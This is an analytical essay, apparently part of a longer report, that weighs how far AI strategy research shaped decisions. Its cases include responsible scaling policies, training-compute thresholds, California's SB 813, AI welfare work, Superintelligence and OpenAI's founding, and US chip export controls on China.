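Supporters of AI strategy research attribute some choices by companies and governments to particular papers, books and proposals. They have published several lists of these examples, and most of the lists come from people who worked in the field, paid for its research or recruit for it.

### The published lists

In a note to *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser listed the research since 2015 that he had found especially informative. Besides the forecasts, chip studies and book mentioned earlier, the list includes measurements by OpenAI's researchers, such as how fast the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing. Strategists therefore learned some of what they knew from technical work. But Muehlhauser chose research that had helped him think, which is a lower standard than changing a decision,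 and his own foundation had produced or funded much of it.

A footnote in the AI Safety Fundamentals career guide lists four successes, described as a guess. One is work on chip supply chains, which arguably showed that AI hardware could offer a way to reduce risk. Another is Open Philanthropy's research on timelines, which arguably made it clear that transformative AI could plausibly arrive this century. The other two are increasingly concrete proposals for governing AI, and research on takeoff speeds that led many people in the field to take gradual progress seriously. Two of the four also appear on Muehlhauser's list, and the guide relies on his advice elsewhere, so the lists aren't independent. All four are mainly changes in what people in the field believed or proposed.

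Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives a much longer account of a single institution. He worked there and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. Much of his evidence of political influence concerns access. Eight staff members spoke to the UK parliament, some junior researchers worked temporarily in government, and the prime minister quoted Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* at the United Nations. Access suggests interest in the researchers' views, but it doesn't show that those views changed any decisions.

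In 2026, the career guide 80,000 Hours credited macrostrategy researchers with drawing attention to AI welfare, the interests of future generations and the suffering of wild animals. It also noted that Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office and contributed to a UN report that called for AI regulation and new institutions to govern existential risks. 80,000 Hours described these proposals as "in keeping with" many of Ord's ideas, but that similarity doesn't show that he influenced them.

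Such claims can be tested by asking whether the research came before the decision, who brought it to the decision makers, whether they would have done much the same without it, and whether the decision helped. In Ord's case, the book came first and he brought the ideas to the UN himself. But Sandberg says the pandemic had made global risks far more salient to decision makers, so the UN might have called for something similar anyway. Whether the report helped depends on what governments did with its recommendations.

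### Company safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are the best-documented case, because people who designed them have described what they wanted and what happened. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposes that a developer state in advance which dangerous capabilities its protections can handle, test its models, and pause further improvements if its protections are no longer adequate for their capabilities. For example, if a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to make it refuse such requests very reliably before letting anyone use it. The developer would also have to stop thieves from copying the model.

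METR published this proposal on 26 September 2023. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the company's first version to 19 September, a week earlier. The proposal probably reached Anthropic privately before either document appeared, though the evidence comes mostly from people who made the proposal. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls working with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea, and METR credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with much of the design.

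About a year after Anthropic adopted the policy, Karnofsky started spending much of his time advising the company on it, and this became his main task when he joined the staff. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to test their models for severe risks and publish frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that three of them already had detailed policies.

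Companies would probably have tested for dangerous capabilities without the proposal. Karnofsky says there was already a lot of interest in such tests, and several companies had told the White House that they would check whether their systems could replicate themselves. The proposal's more distinctive contribution was to tie the results to specific safeguards.

Karnofsky's best evidence that this changed a company's behaviour is Anthropic's work against "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. He believes that without something very much like the policy, Anthropic would not have protected its models as well against jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons. This protection required staff across the company to run filters in live products, handle customers' complaints about false alarms, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners offering the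 models on other platforms used the same filters. Busy people in other departments had a reason to help because the leadership had publicly declared the goal.

Karnofsky's job was to make the policy work, which may bias his account, but he describes a plausible mechanism in detail. He also admits he is unsure whether the protection was worth all the effort. He is less positive about the policy's effect on security. It led staff to concentrate on preventing the theft of models, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems, and he worries that they neglected many smaller, less glamorous improvements as a result.

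In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the part of the proposal that had attracted most attention, its pledge to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said such a promise made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The pledge had always included an exception. METR's 2023 proposal allowed a company to continue in some circumstances if its rivals posed an unacceptable danger, provided it openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's policy contained a similar exception, at first for an "extreme emergency" and later in broader terms.

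Karnofsky says he wanted to give companies a reason to hurry with safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. But METR listed readiness to pause among the key components of a good policy, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a firm commitment.

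The plan had also assumed that tests would show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous. Anthropic found that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model would give serious help to an attacker. A test flags 95 per cent of models that would and 80 per cent of models that would not. If the test flags the model, the chance that it is dangerous becomes

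(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.19 / 0.83, or about 23 per cent.

The company cannot dismiss a 23 per cent chance, but a government that was unconvinced by 20 per cent will probably not be convinced by 23. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky said the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large randomised trial. The policy depended on reliable tests, although METR had warned in 2023 that these might be impossible to build without constant false alarms.

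The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason to understate the danger. If it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop developing new models while its rivals continued. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model fell short of the threshold or that safeguards would be ready in time. He had argued for about a year that Anthropic should drop the pledge, and he led the revision, so he is also defending his own work.

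*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, is a more independent assessment from the Centre for the Governance of AI, although the Centre began as a team at the Future of Humanity Institute. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and might encourage other companies to weaken their promises. They later became more positive because Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including models it used only internally. They also thought it better to admit a constraint than to keep a promise the company would not honour. But they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress.

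They counted eleven other companies that had adopted similar frameworks. California, New York and the EU have also made such frameworks part of their rules. Karnofsky agrees that much of the most promising regulation requires companies to have something like a responsible scaling policy, but he doesn't think any government has come close to requiring particular ambitious safeguards or a pause. The researchers seem to have influenced what companies publish and, in at least one company, how hard staff worked on a safeguard. It is much less clear how much they reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

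### Training-compute thresholds

Several governments use the amount of computation in a training run to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny. Computation is measured in arithmetic operations, and the largest runs use more than 10²⁵ of them.

| Rule | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | The developer reports to the government on training, security and safety tests |
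| EU AI Act of 2024 | 10²⁵ operations | Regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 of 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | The developer has transparency duties, and the largest developers must publish a safety framework |

Research on the idea came before all three. OpenAI published its measurements of training computation in 2018. In July 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and many co-authors from research groups and AI companies, discussed such thresholds and gave 10²⁶ operations as an example. The White House used the same number three months later.

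There is also a plausible route from Anderljung's paper to the order, through the think tank RAND. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND researchers had helped draft the order, including its reporting requirements. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had previously worked in the White House and founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had studied computing power as a policy tool. This doesn't prove that anybody copied the number from the paper, because the same small group of specialists may have discussed it privately before either document appeared.

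Officials would have needed some way to identify the most powerful models even without the research. The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in July 2023 covered models more powerful than the best ones then available. That definition would be hard to enforce, since two companies could disagree about which model was more powerful. Developers can estimate how much computation training will use before it starts, so computation is an obvious candidate for a legal threshold. The research probably made it quicker and easier for officials to choose computation, but they might well have done so anyway.

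The tenfold difference between the American and European thresholds also shows how little the research settled. It supported using computation as a measure, but officials still had to decide how many developers to cover. The right threshold also changes over time. Epoch AI's estimates quoted earlier imply that each year, better algorithms let developers do three times as much with the same computation. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation run with 10²⁶ / 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is still above the EU's threshold but far below California's.

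A threshold determines whom a rule covers, so its value depends on what the rule requires. The American order mainly required reports, and President Trump revoked it after less than fifteen months. The same threshold could have been used in a licensing law, which some strategists would consider much more useful and others much more harmful.

### Regulatory markets and California's SB 813

In 2019 Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI safety. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that let standards slip.

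California's SB 813, signed into law in September 2026, began with a related idea. Under the version legislators considered in spring 2025, the state's attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain some protection against lawsuits from people harmed by its system. Both schemes rely on private bodies under public supervision, and the paper appeared about six years before the bill.

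Clark and Hadfield wanted to make buying regulation compulsory, while the 2025 bill offered a legal advantage to developers who volunteered. In this respect, the bill is closer to a 2025 proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball, which also offered protection from lawsuits in exchange for certification. The most likely path from the 2019 paper to the bill is therefore through several people who adapted the idea, including those at Fathom, a non-profit that promoted the legislation.

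Legislators also had much older examples to draw on. Private societies have inspected ships for insurers since the eighteenth century, and private laboratories certify electrical goods. Hadfield had argued for licensed private regulators before she applied the idea to AI. Someone who knew these examples could have written a similar bill without reading any AI strategy research. Early drafts, correspondence with the bill's sponsors or testimony from its drafters could show who influenced whom. Without such evidence, it is fair to say that the bill resembles regulatory markets, but too strong to say that it came directly from that proposal.

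It's too early to say whether the law has helped. The paper's most important prediction is that supervised private regulators will compete on quality. They could instead compete by being lenient, as the credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The state can begin to find out which happens by comparing the records of certified and uncertified developers, though companies that are already careful may be more likely to seek certification.

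### AI welfare

According to 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pioneered the idea that AI systems might be conscious or deserve moral consideration, and the subject is now on the agenda at Anthropic. They were not the first to raise the question, since philosophers had already discussed the moral standing of machines for decades. Their contributions were more specific, such as asking in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) how society should treat digital beings that could need or benefit from far more resources than a human.

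It is unusually easy to trace how this work reached a company. Sandberg records that Robert Long led a programme on digital minds at the Future of Humanity Institute. Long then worked with Patrick Butlin and others on a 2023 report that used neuroscientific theories of consciousness to assess existing AI systems. In November 2024 he co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, which urged companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies. His co-author Kyle Fish had recently joined Anthropic to work on AI welfare. Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare in 2025, and later that year let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations.

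The people who developed the arguments therefore helped bring them into the company, and the research came first. But companies would probably have faced the question before long. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, attracted worldwide attention by claiming that Google's chatbot was sentient. As chatbots became more fluent, more users were likely to think the same, whatever philosophers had written. The researchers may mainly have influenced how early Anthropic acted and whether it had a serious method available. The evidence for other companies is weaker, since 80,000 Hours says only that some researchers at those companies are considering whether AI could be conscious.

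Nobody knows whether current AI systems have any welfare, so nobody can yet tell whether these measures benefit them. Letting a model leave an abusive conversation barely inconveniences users, so it may be worthwhile even if the chance that it helps is small. Larger concessions would be harder to justify on such weak evidence.

### *Superintelligence* and the founding of AI companies

The lists mostly leave out cases where influential strategy research may have made things worse, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Sandberg says it grew out of one chapter of a planned book on existential risk, became a bestseller and helped start a worldwide conversation about AI. Critics suspect it also encouraged people to build the systems it warned about, because readers convinced that superintelligence could decide humanity's future may want to make sure the right people develop it.

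The book cannot have caused the founding of DeepMind, which began in 2010. One of its founders, Demis Hassabis, spoke at a conference that Bostrom's institute held in January 2011, where attendees received an early version of the manuscript. This shows only that the company and the researchers knew each other early on.

The case is stronger for OpenAI. Elon Musk publicly recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014, and Sam Altman did so early in 2015. In a May 2015 email, later made public in a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He had started from the danger of AI and concluded that there should be another competitor. He and Musk founded OpenAI with several others that December.

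Musk and Altman had other reasons to start OpenAI. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, progress in machine learning was attracting a lot of money, and Musk already worried about Google's intentions. The book may have made the danger more vivid to them, or only given them a respectable source for what they already believed. Without it, OpenAI might have started later or with less emphasis on safety.

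Even if the book contributed, it is unclear whether it did harm. OpenAI employed researchers who worked on alignment, and it may have made the public aware of powerful AI earlier than Google would have. But OpenAI also intensified competition. Bostrom and two colleagues modeled this danger mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams neglect safety when the winner takes everything. A reader could accept Bostrom's account of the stakes but ignore his warning about racing.

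Sandberg's section on where the institute failed covers university politics, poor communication with other parts of the university, and a management structure that did not keep up with the institute's growth. He does not consider whether any of the institute's ideas did harm. That omission is understandable in a farewell report by a member of staff, but someone else has to examine whether they did.

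### *Situational Awareness* and the race with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on economic growth and existential risk as an intern at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining OpenAI. In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he argued that human-level AI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He thought the United States had to stay ahead of China, protect its AI companies from spies, and eventually run a government project to build superintelligence.

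The essays spread quickly among investors and people in politics, and Ivanka Trump recommended them that September. In November, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to develop artificial general intelligence. The proposal strongly resembles Aschenbrenner's, and the timing is consistent with his essays having influenced the commission.

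But American officials had been talking about a race for years. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, a commission created by Congress recommended a large American response in 2021, and the Biden administration restricted chip exports in 2022. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, many people would have worried about China even without Aschenbrenner's essays. The essays probably did more to connect an existing rivalry with the prospect of superintelligence than to create the rivalry.

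Strategy researchers had also argued against some versions of this story. In 2018 Jeffrey Ding, at the Future of Humanity Institute, published a detailed study of China's AI capabilities. Sandberg says it debunked several widespread misconceptions about the competition. Aschenbrenner's essays reached far more people, perhaps partly because a prediction of a decisive race is easier to remember than a careful correction.

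People who think a wide American lead would leave time for safety may regard his influence as good, while those who expect both countries to take greater risks in a race will regard it as harmful. Evidence about who read the essays cannot settle that disagreement.

### *AI 2027* among officials

JD Vance, the US vice president, told an interviewer in May 2025 that he had read the AI 2027 scenario, published the month before. When asked whether the United States might pause AI development if it became dangerous, he worried that China would not pause too. Despite having read the scenario, he saw the choice as a competition, much as other officials did.

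An official can read the scenario without changing a policy because of it. Clear evidence of success would be an official naming a decision the scenario changed, or a document showing the change. The reports of Vance's interest contain neither.

The scenario worked largely as advocacy. Its main text tells a dramatic story in which readers choose between a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. In the slowdown ending, the White House centralizes control of computing power and invites outside experts to oversee the work. Readers can easily take this ending as a policy recommendation, especially since the alternative is a catastrophe, though the authors say it isn't one. The technical forecasts are on separate pages, which most readers probably never saw.

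The research still helped the advocacy by giving specialists a reason to take the story seriously and preparing the authors for questions from sceptics. A congressional aide might ask why developers can't simply program an AI system with the goals they want, and someone who knows only the story would struggle to answer. But the research did not have to be right to have this effect. As described earlier, events in 2025 moved more slowly than the scenario predicted, and by then the scenario had already reached its audience.

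The authors might now achieve more by meeting officials personally than by writing another forecast. They could ask which constraints the officials face and suggest specific measures that fit those constraints. This would bring their work closer to Green-Lowe's kind of advocacy, though it would still depend on knowledge they had spent years acquiring.

### What the remembered cases have in common

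Ideas seem to keep more of their original meaning when their authors or close colleagues help put them into practice. Karnofsky could explain what he wanted from a safety framework and later try to correct its flaws, and people who had written about AI welfare could work on it inside a company. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner had much less control over what their readers did. But people who move between a research group and a company may be slow to notice that a shared assumption is wrong.

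Companies and governments tended to accept the less demanding parts of an idea, such as published frameworks, reports and thresholds, much more readily than promises to stop. Similarly, the American cities mostly adopted small changes to letters they already sent. A proposal can therefore appear successful even after losing the part meant to prevent a disaster.

Events often made decision-makers more receptive to proposals. Governments became far more interested in AI after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and researchers who already had a proposal were well placed to help. This makes their influence harder to judge, because an event that creates an audience for one proposal also encourages other people to develop similar ones.

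These lessons all come from cases that people remember. Sandberg reports that between November 2005 and July 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute alone produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books. Much of its early work was on the ethics of human enhancement, which it moved away from around 2010 because the likely impact had come to seem minor compared with other issues. Some of that work may have been excellent, but it rarely appears in accounts of research changing the world.

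Memory can also distort how much good or harm research appears to have done. Suppose research has influenced 20 decisions, 10 for the better and 10 for the worse. If the people compiling a list remember 9 of the good decisions and 3 of the bad ones, 75 per cent of the cases on the list will be successes, although the true figure is 50 per cent. A list can also overstate the harm, since outsiders may remember a famous book that seems to have started a race and never hear about a private conversation that prevented a bad law.

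A foundation could get a better estimate by choosing 50 of its old strategy grants at random and asking the same four questions about each, which would show how often research changes no decision. It could also pick 50 important AI decisions and ask the officials and company staff involved what influenced them, before mentioning any particular research. That would show how often people make such decisions without using strategy research.

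## Chip export controls as a test case

Muehlhauser and the AI Safety Fundamentals guide count research on the chip supply chain as a success of AI strategy research. Much of that research came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In October 2022 the United States cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and from much of the equipment needed to make them. Several officials who designed the policy had recently worked at CSET, so the route from the research to the policy is unusually well documented.

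### What CSET found

A chip factory, or "fab", uses light to print circuits onto silicon, a step called photolithography. Printing finer patterns makes the transistors smaller, and chips with smaller transistors do more calculations for the same money. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) identified photolithography machines as a key constraint on China, because only companies in the Netherlands and Japan sold the essential ones.

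In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) explained how so few countries came to control the industry. Each new generation of fab costs more than the last, and a leading one now costs over $10 billion, so companies keep dropping out. In 2019, 94 companies could make chips with 180-nanometre transistors or planned to, compared with only three for 5-nanometre transistors. Equipment makes up as much as 80 per cent of the cost of building a fab, and companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had over 90 per cent of the world market for it. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, made the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used for the most advanced chips.

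China made about 2 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment. By 2017, one of its state funds had spent $12.7 billion on the chip industry, with 65 per cent going to chip factories and only 8 per cent to equipment and materials. China was therefore paying for factories that could not run without foreign machines.

Khan and Flynn estimated what would happen if the three countries stopped selling China equipment for making chips of 45 nanometres or smaller. As China's existing machines wore out, its share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 to 0.2 per cent when capacity is weighted by chip quality. They expected equipment makers to lose little in the long run, because other countries would build the chip factories that China could not.

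Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, turned this into a decision tree. The first choice was for the United States and its allies to refuse most licences for advanced lithography machines, some materials and the software that fabs need. If that failed, they could restrict the software and intellectual property that Chinese companies use to design chips. The paper also listed controls on cloud computing, because companies barred from buying chips could still rent access to them.

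Khan advised the allies to keep selling China chips for peaceful, commercial uses. This would give Chinese companies less reason to buy from Chinese fabs and let the allies deny chips to military or surveillance users. He also advised against acting alone when other countries could supply the same goods.

His co-author, Carrick Flynn, had argued in 2017 that most AI policy work should wait for disentanglement research. Within three years, Flynn was recommending a specific policy to three governments.

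### From the think tank to the rule

Khan and his colleagues published before the decision and largely brought the ideas into government themselves. CSET's director, Jason Matheny, joined the White House in 2021, as did Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra. Chris McGuire joined them from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created by Congress that also recommended chip controls. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), an analyst at another Washington think tank calls CSET and the commission the two most influential outside institutions on the subject.

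According to a Carnegie Endowment history of President Biden's China policy (2026), cabinet-level officials approved a technology strategy in the summer of 2021, and a first plan for the controls was ready late that year. Treasury officials then argued that China would catch up anyway, and that keeping it dependent on American technology would give the United States more leverage. But Biden sided with the National Security Council, where Chhabra and McGuire worked. In August 2022 China held large military exercises after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and one official said this "enabled us to pull the trigger".

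The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, published the rule on 7 October 2022. It restricted chipmaking equipment much as CSET had suggested, and the bureau would refuse most licence applications. In its opening pages, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies the restrictions by pointing to China's military modernisation, nuclear weapons and surveillance, and cites an assessment by American intelligence agencies.

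But on chips, the rule went against Khan's published advice. The United States, acting alone, stopped selling China its most advanced AI chips, even for commercial use. On this point, Treasury's argument for keeping China dependent was closer to Khan's than the final policy was.

The commission had recommended staying at least two generations ahead, but the administration had reasons to go further and sought the largest lead it could. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan says that 2020 research on "scaling laws", which describe how AI improves with more computation, convinced him and others that computing power would be decisive. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials also worried that China could match advanced chips by combining many older ones.

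### Whether the United States would have done it anyway

American security officials were already moving in this direction. In 2018 the United States briefly cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts. In 2019 it restricted exports to Huawei, but suppliers kept selling from factories abroad. In 2020 the Trump administration responded with the "foreign direct product rule", which covers goods made anywhere with American technology. It also restricted exports to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its best machines to China. In their paper, Khan and Flynn praised the Dutch government for having already refused to renew a licence for EUV exports.

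The think tank CNAS was making the same argument as CSET. *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020), from CNAS, called for a new approach to technology exports in the same month as Khan and Flynn's paper. McGuire told The Wire China that analysts had found the chokepoint and the Trump administration had shown that the government had the legal tools to use it.

So the United States would probably have tightened controls on Chinese chipmaking even without CSET. But the ban on AI chips depended on a belief about computing power that few senior officials held in 2021. Officials might well have reached the same conclusion in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the rule. By then, though, Chinese companies could have bought large numbers of the H100, Nvidia's most powerful chip in 2022. CSET's researchers probably made the policy earlier and stricter, which is important if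 early access to chips matters.

### Revisions, leaks and reversals

The first version of the controls had an obvious gap. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800, which the Bureau of Industry and Security itself considered nearly as good for training AI, according to CSIS (2025). The Wire China describes most of the changes below, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* cover the 2026 changes.

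| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The rules cover the A800 and H800, and overseas facilities of companies based in China |
| December 2024 | They add high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more foreign-made equipment, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands |
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues a worldwide framework for AI chip sales, which the Trump administration later drops |
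| August 2025 | The Trump administration lifts its own ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Officials start to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | New rules limit sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access |

According to Rhodium Group's *All In*, the 2023 revision was also a warning to chip designers not to bother developing powerful chips for the Chinese market, because the rules would eventually be extended to cover them.

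Buchanan says that with hindsight he would have used the 2023 measure of chip performance in 2022 and restricted high-bandwidth memory sooner. The equipment controls also had gaps. His interviewer described a chart showing that exports of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the rules took effect, and pointed out that officials might list one fab but not the one across the street. Such sales could help China stockpile machines before the next restriction.

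Nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers have brought into China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion, but The Wire China reported growing evidence of it in 2025. American officials worried particularly about purchases through the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Legal sales were also large. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of the company's total revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent.

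Among other conditions, the H200 rule capped shipments to China and Macau at half the number going to American customers and required a third party in the United States to test the chips. In July 2026, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese buyers had licences but hardly any chips had arrived. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter ending on 25 October, but said in November that it had stopped shipping them.

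The company did not explain why. By then, the Chinese government was also restricting imports. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet allowed them into the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

### Whether the controls slowed China

There is some evidence that they did. Khan and Flynn predicted that without EUV machines, Chinese fabs would not get beyond 7 nanometres for the foreseeable future. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, which surprised many people in Washington but was within that limit. CSET described China in 2021 as three generations and six years behind in chipmaking. More recent evidence is less direct. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and large Chinese companies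 still wanted it in 2026, which suggests that they could not get enough chips of that quality from domestic suppliers.

The gap in AI models is smaller. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That estimate doesn't show how much of the lag the controls caused, because Chinese developers might have trailed anyway.

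A simple calculation shows why a large disadvantage in hardware may produce only a short delay. Suppose Chinese developers have a tenth of the computing power of American ones but equally good algorithms, and that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year in both countries, the rate Epoch AI's figures gave for 2020 to 2025. Chinese developers then reach any given level later by

log 10 / log 10.7 = 0.97 years, or about 12 months.

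If smuggling, stockpiles and rented data centres raise their share to a fifth, the delay falls to about 8 months. The same restriction causes a longer delay when AI improves more slowly. At the 3.6-fold annual growth Cotra and Davidson had expected, a tenth of the computing power would mean a delay of about 22 months.

Buchanan defends the controls as a way to gain time, and says the United States gets "zero points" if it doesn't use that time. He mainly wants the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Someone worried about a catastrophe would want developers to use the time to work on safety, but the controls don't make them do that.

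Critics argue that the controls pushed China to build its own industry. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* says that China is investing more in advanced chips, while American companies lose sales that would have paid for their next generation of technology. The Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* (2026), an opinion piece, notes that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. But Huawei might have grown quickly without the controls, because demand for AI chips has soared in many countries. Its revenue is also weak evidence of how good its chips are.

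China had already been seeking independence for years. Khan and Flynn reported in 2020 that it planned to spend $150 billion on its chip industry over ten years. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* dates the decisive change in Chinese thinking to the American restrictions of April 2018. The 2022 controls therefore did not start this effort, but they probably made it more urgent and left Chinese chip designers with less foreign competition. By 2026 Beijing was rejecting chips that Washington had approved, so Treasury's plan to keep China dependent may no longer be possible, and nobody can say whether it would have worked in 2022.

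The effect on the rivalry is just as hard to isolate. China responded by restricting exports of critical minerals. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that China threatened further countermeasures after the new American rules that November. The Carnegie Endowment lists the 2022 controls, Pelosi's visit and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as three disputes that had badly damaged relations by that autumn. Biden and Xi Jinping met a few weeks later and restored some contact, so the damage was not permanent. But a government that believes its rival is trying to hold it back will be harder to persuade to slow AI development by agreement.

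### Convincing, thorough and correct

The chip research meets Muehlhauser's three conditions to very different degrees. It convinced the people who mattered in 2022, although some of them had written it. It never persuaded Treasury, and the Trump administration later treated the controls partly as something to bargain with. Former officials told The Wire China that the National Security Council had lost much of its technical staff, and one compared the situation to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Research that influences government mainly through the people who did it can lose much of that influence when they leave.

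The research was also thorough enough for officials to start drafting. Khan named the machines, materials and software to control, and suggested what to do if the first measures failed. The research helped less with enforcement and with setting performance limits for AI chips, which the papers had not proposed to ban. Buchanan calls the enforcement agency chronically underfunded and says the best argument against the policy, which nobody made to him, was that the government could not carry it out.

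The description of who made which machines seems accurate, and the prediction about EUV has held up fairly well. The forecast that China's quality-weighted share would fall to 0.2 per cent remains untested because it assumed a 45-nanometre limit, whereas the 2022 rule targeted fabs making far more advanced chips. The evidence so far doesn't settle the most important claim, that controls would make the world safer. In its papers, CSET defended that claim mainly by describing how China might misuse advanced chips, and wrote much less about how the controls might affect a race to build powerful AI.

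### Why this research travelled further

Most of what Khan studied already existed. An official who doubted that ASML was the only supplier of EUV machines could ask a chip company, whereas nobody can check in the same way whether slower AI progress would lower the risk of catastrophe. The government could also carry out the recommendations with powers it already had, without a vote in Congress.

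People could also support the policy for different reasons. Buchanan says the official case rested on uses such as nuclear weapons and codebreaking and did not require belief in human-level AI. The Carnegie Endowment reports that some of his colleagues saw the controls as a way to win a race towards it. An official who thought human-level AI was fanciful could still agree with them that China's army should not have the best chips. Broader strategy research rarely has this advantage, because its conclusions often depend on beliefs about advanced AI on which its readers disagree.

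The policy also suited a government that already saw China as a rival. An equally careful study of the same supply chain might have recommended selling China more chips in exchange for safety inspections, but it would have had far fewer allies in Washington. Officials took up the research quickly partly because it fitted what they wanted.

Good opportunities of this kind may be rare. Buchanan recalls Matheny asking how many others there might be, and says the team later did something similar with biological equipment, but he doesn't know of another opportunity on the scale of chips. He also says the theory was not that difficult and several people had worked it out by 2020, but getting the government to act took until October 2022.

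## Strategy, technical and policy work compared

The chip controls drew on technical research, strategy research and policy work inside government. A person choosing a career, or a funder who can pay one more salary, usually has to start with one of the three. They can compare the options by how soon errors show, how results reach decision makers, how replaceable one more worker is, how clearly anyone can attribute the effects, and how the work can do harm.

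### Technical results and their side effects

METR's time horizons are technical work that spread well beyond the people who did it. METR gives AI systems software tasks and estimates, mostly by timing skilled people, how long each would take a human. It then fits a curve to the results, roughly

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is 5 hours and b is 1 (a value chosen for simplicity), the system completes 83 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of twenty-hour tasks. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a company can safely hand over five hours of work.

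Forecasters such as Ajeya Cotra and the AI Futures Project adopted the measure after METR introduced it in March 2025. The International AI Safety Report, which many governments support as a guide for policy, also cites the trend. An official can easily remember one number and compare it across years.

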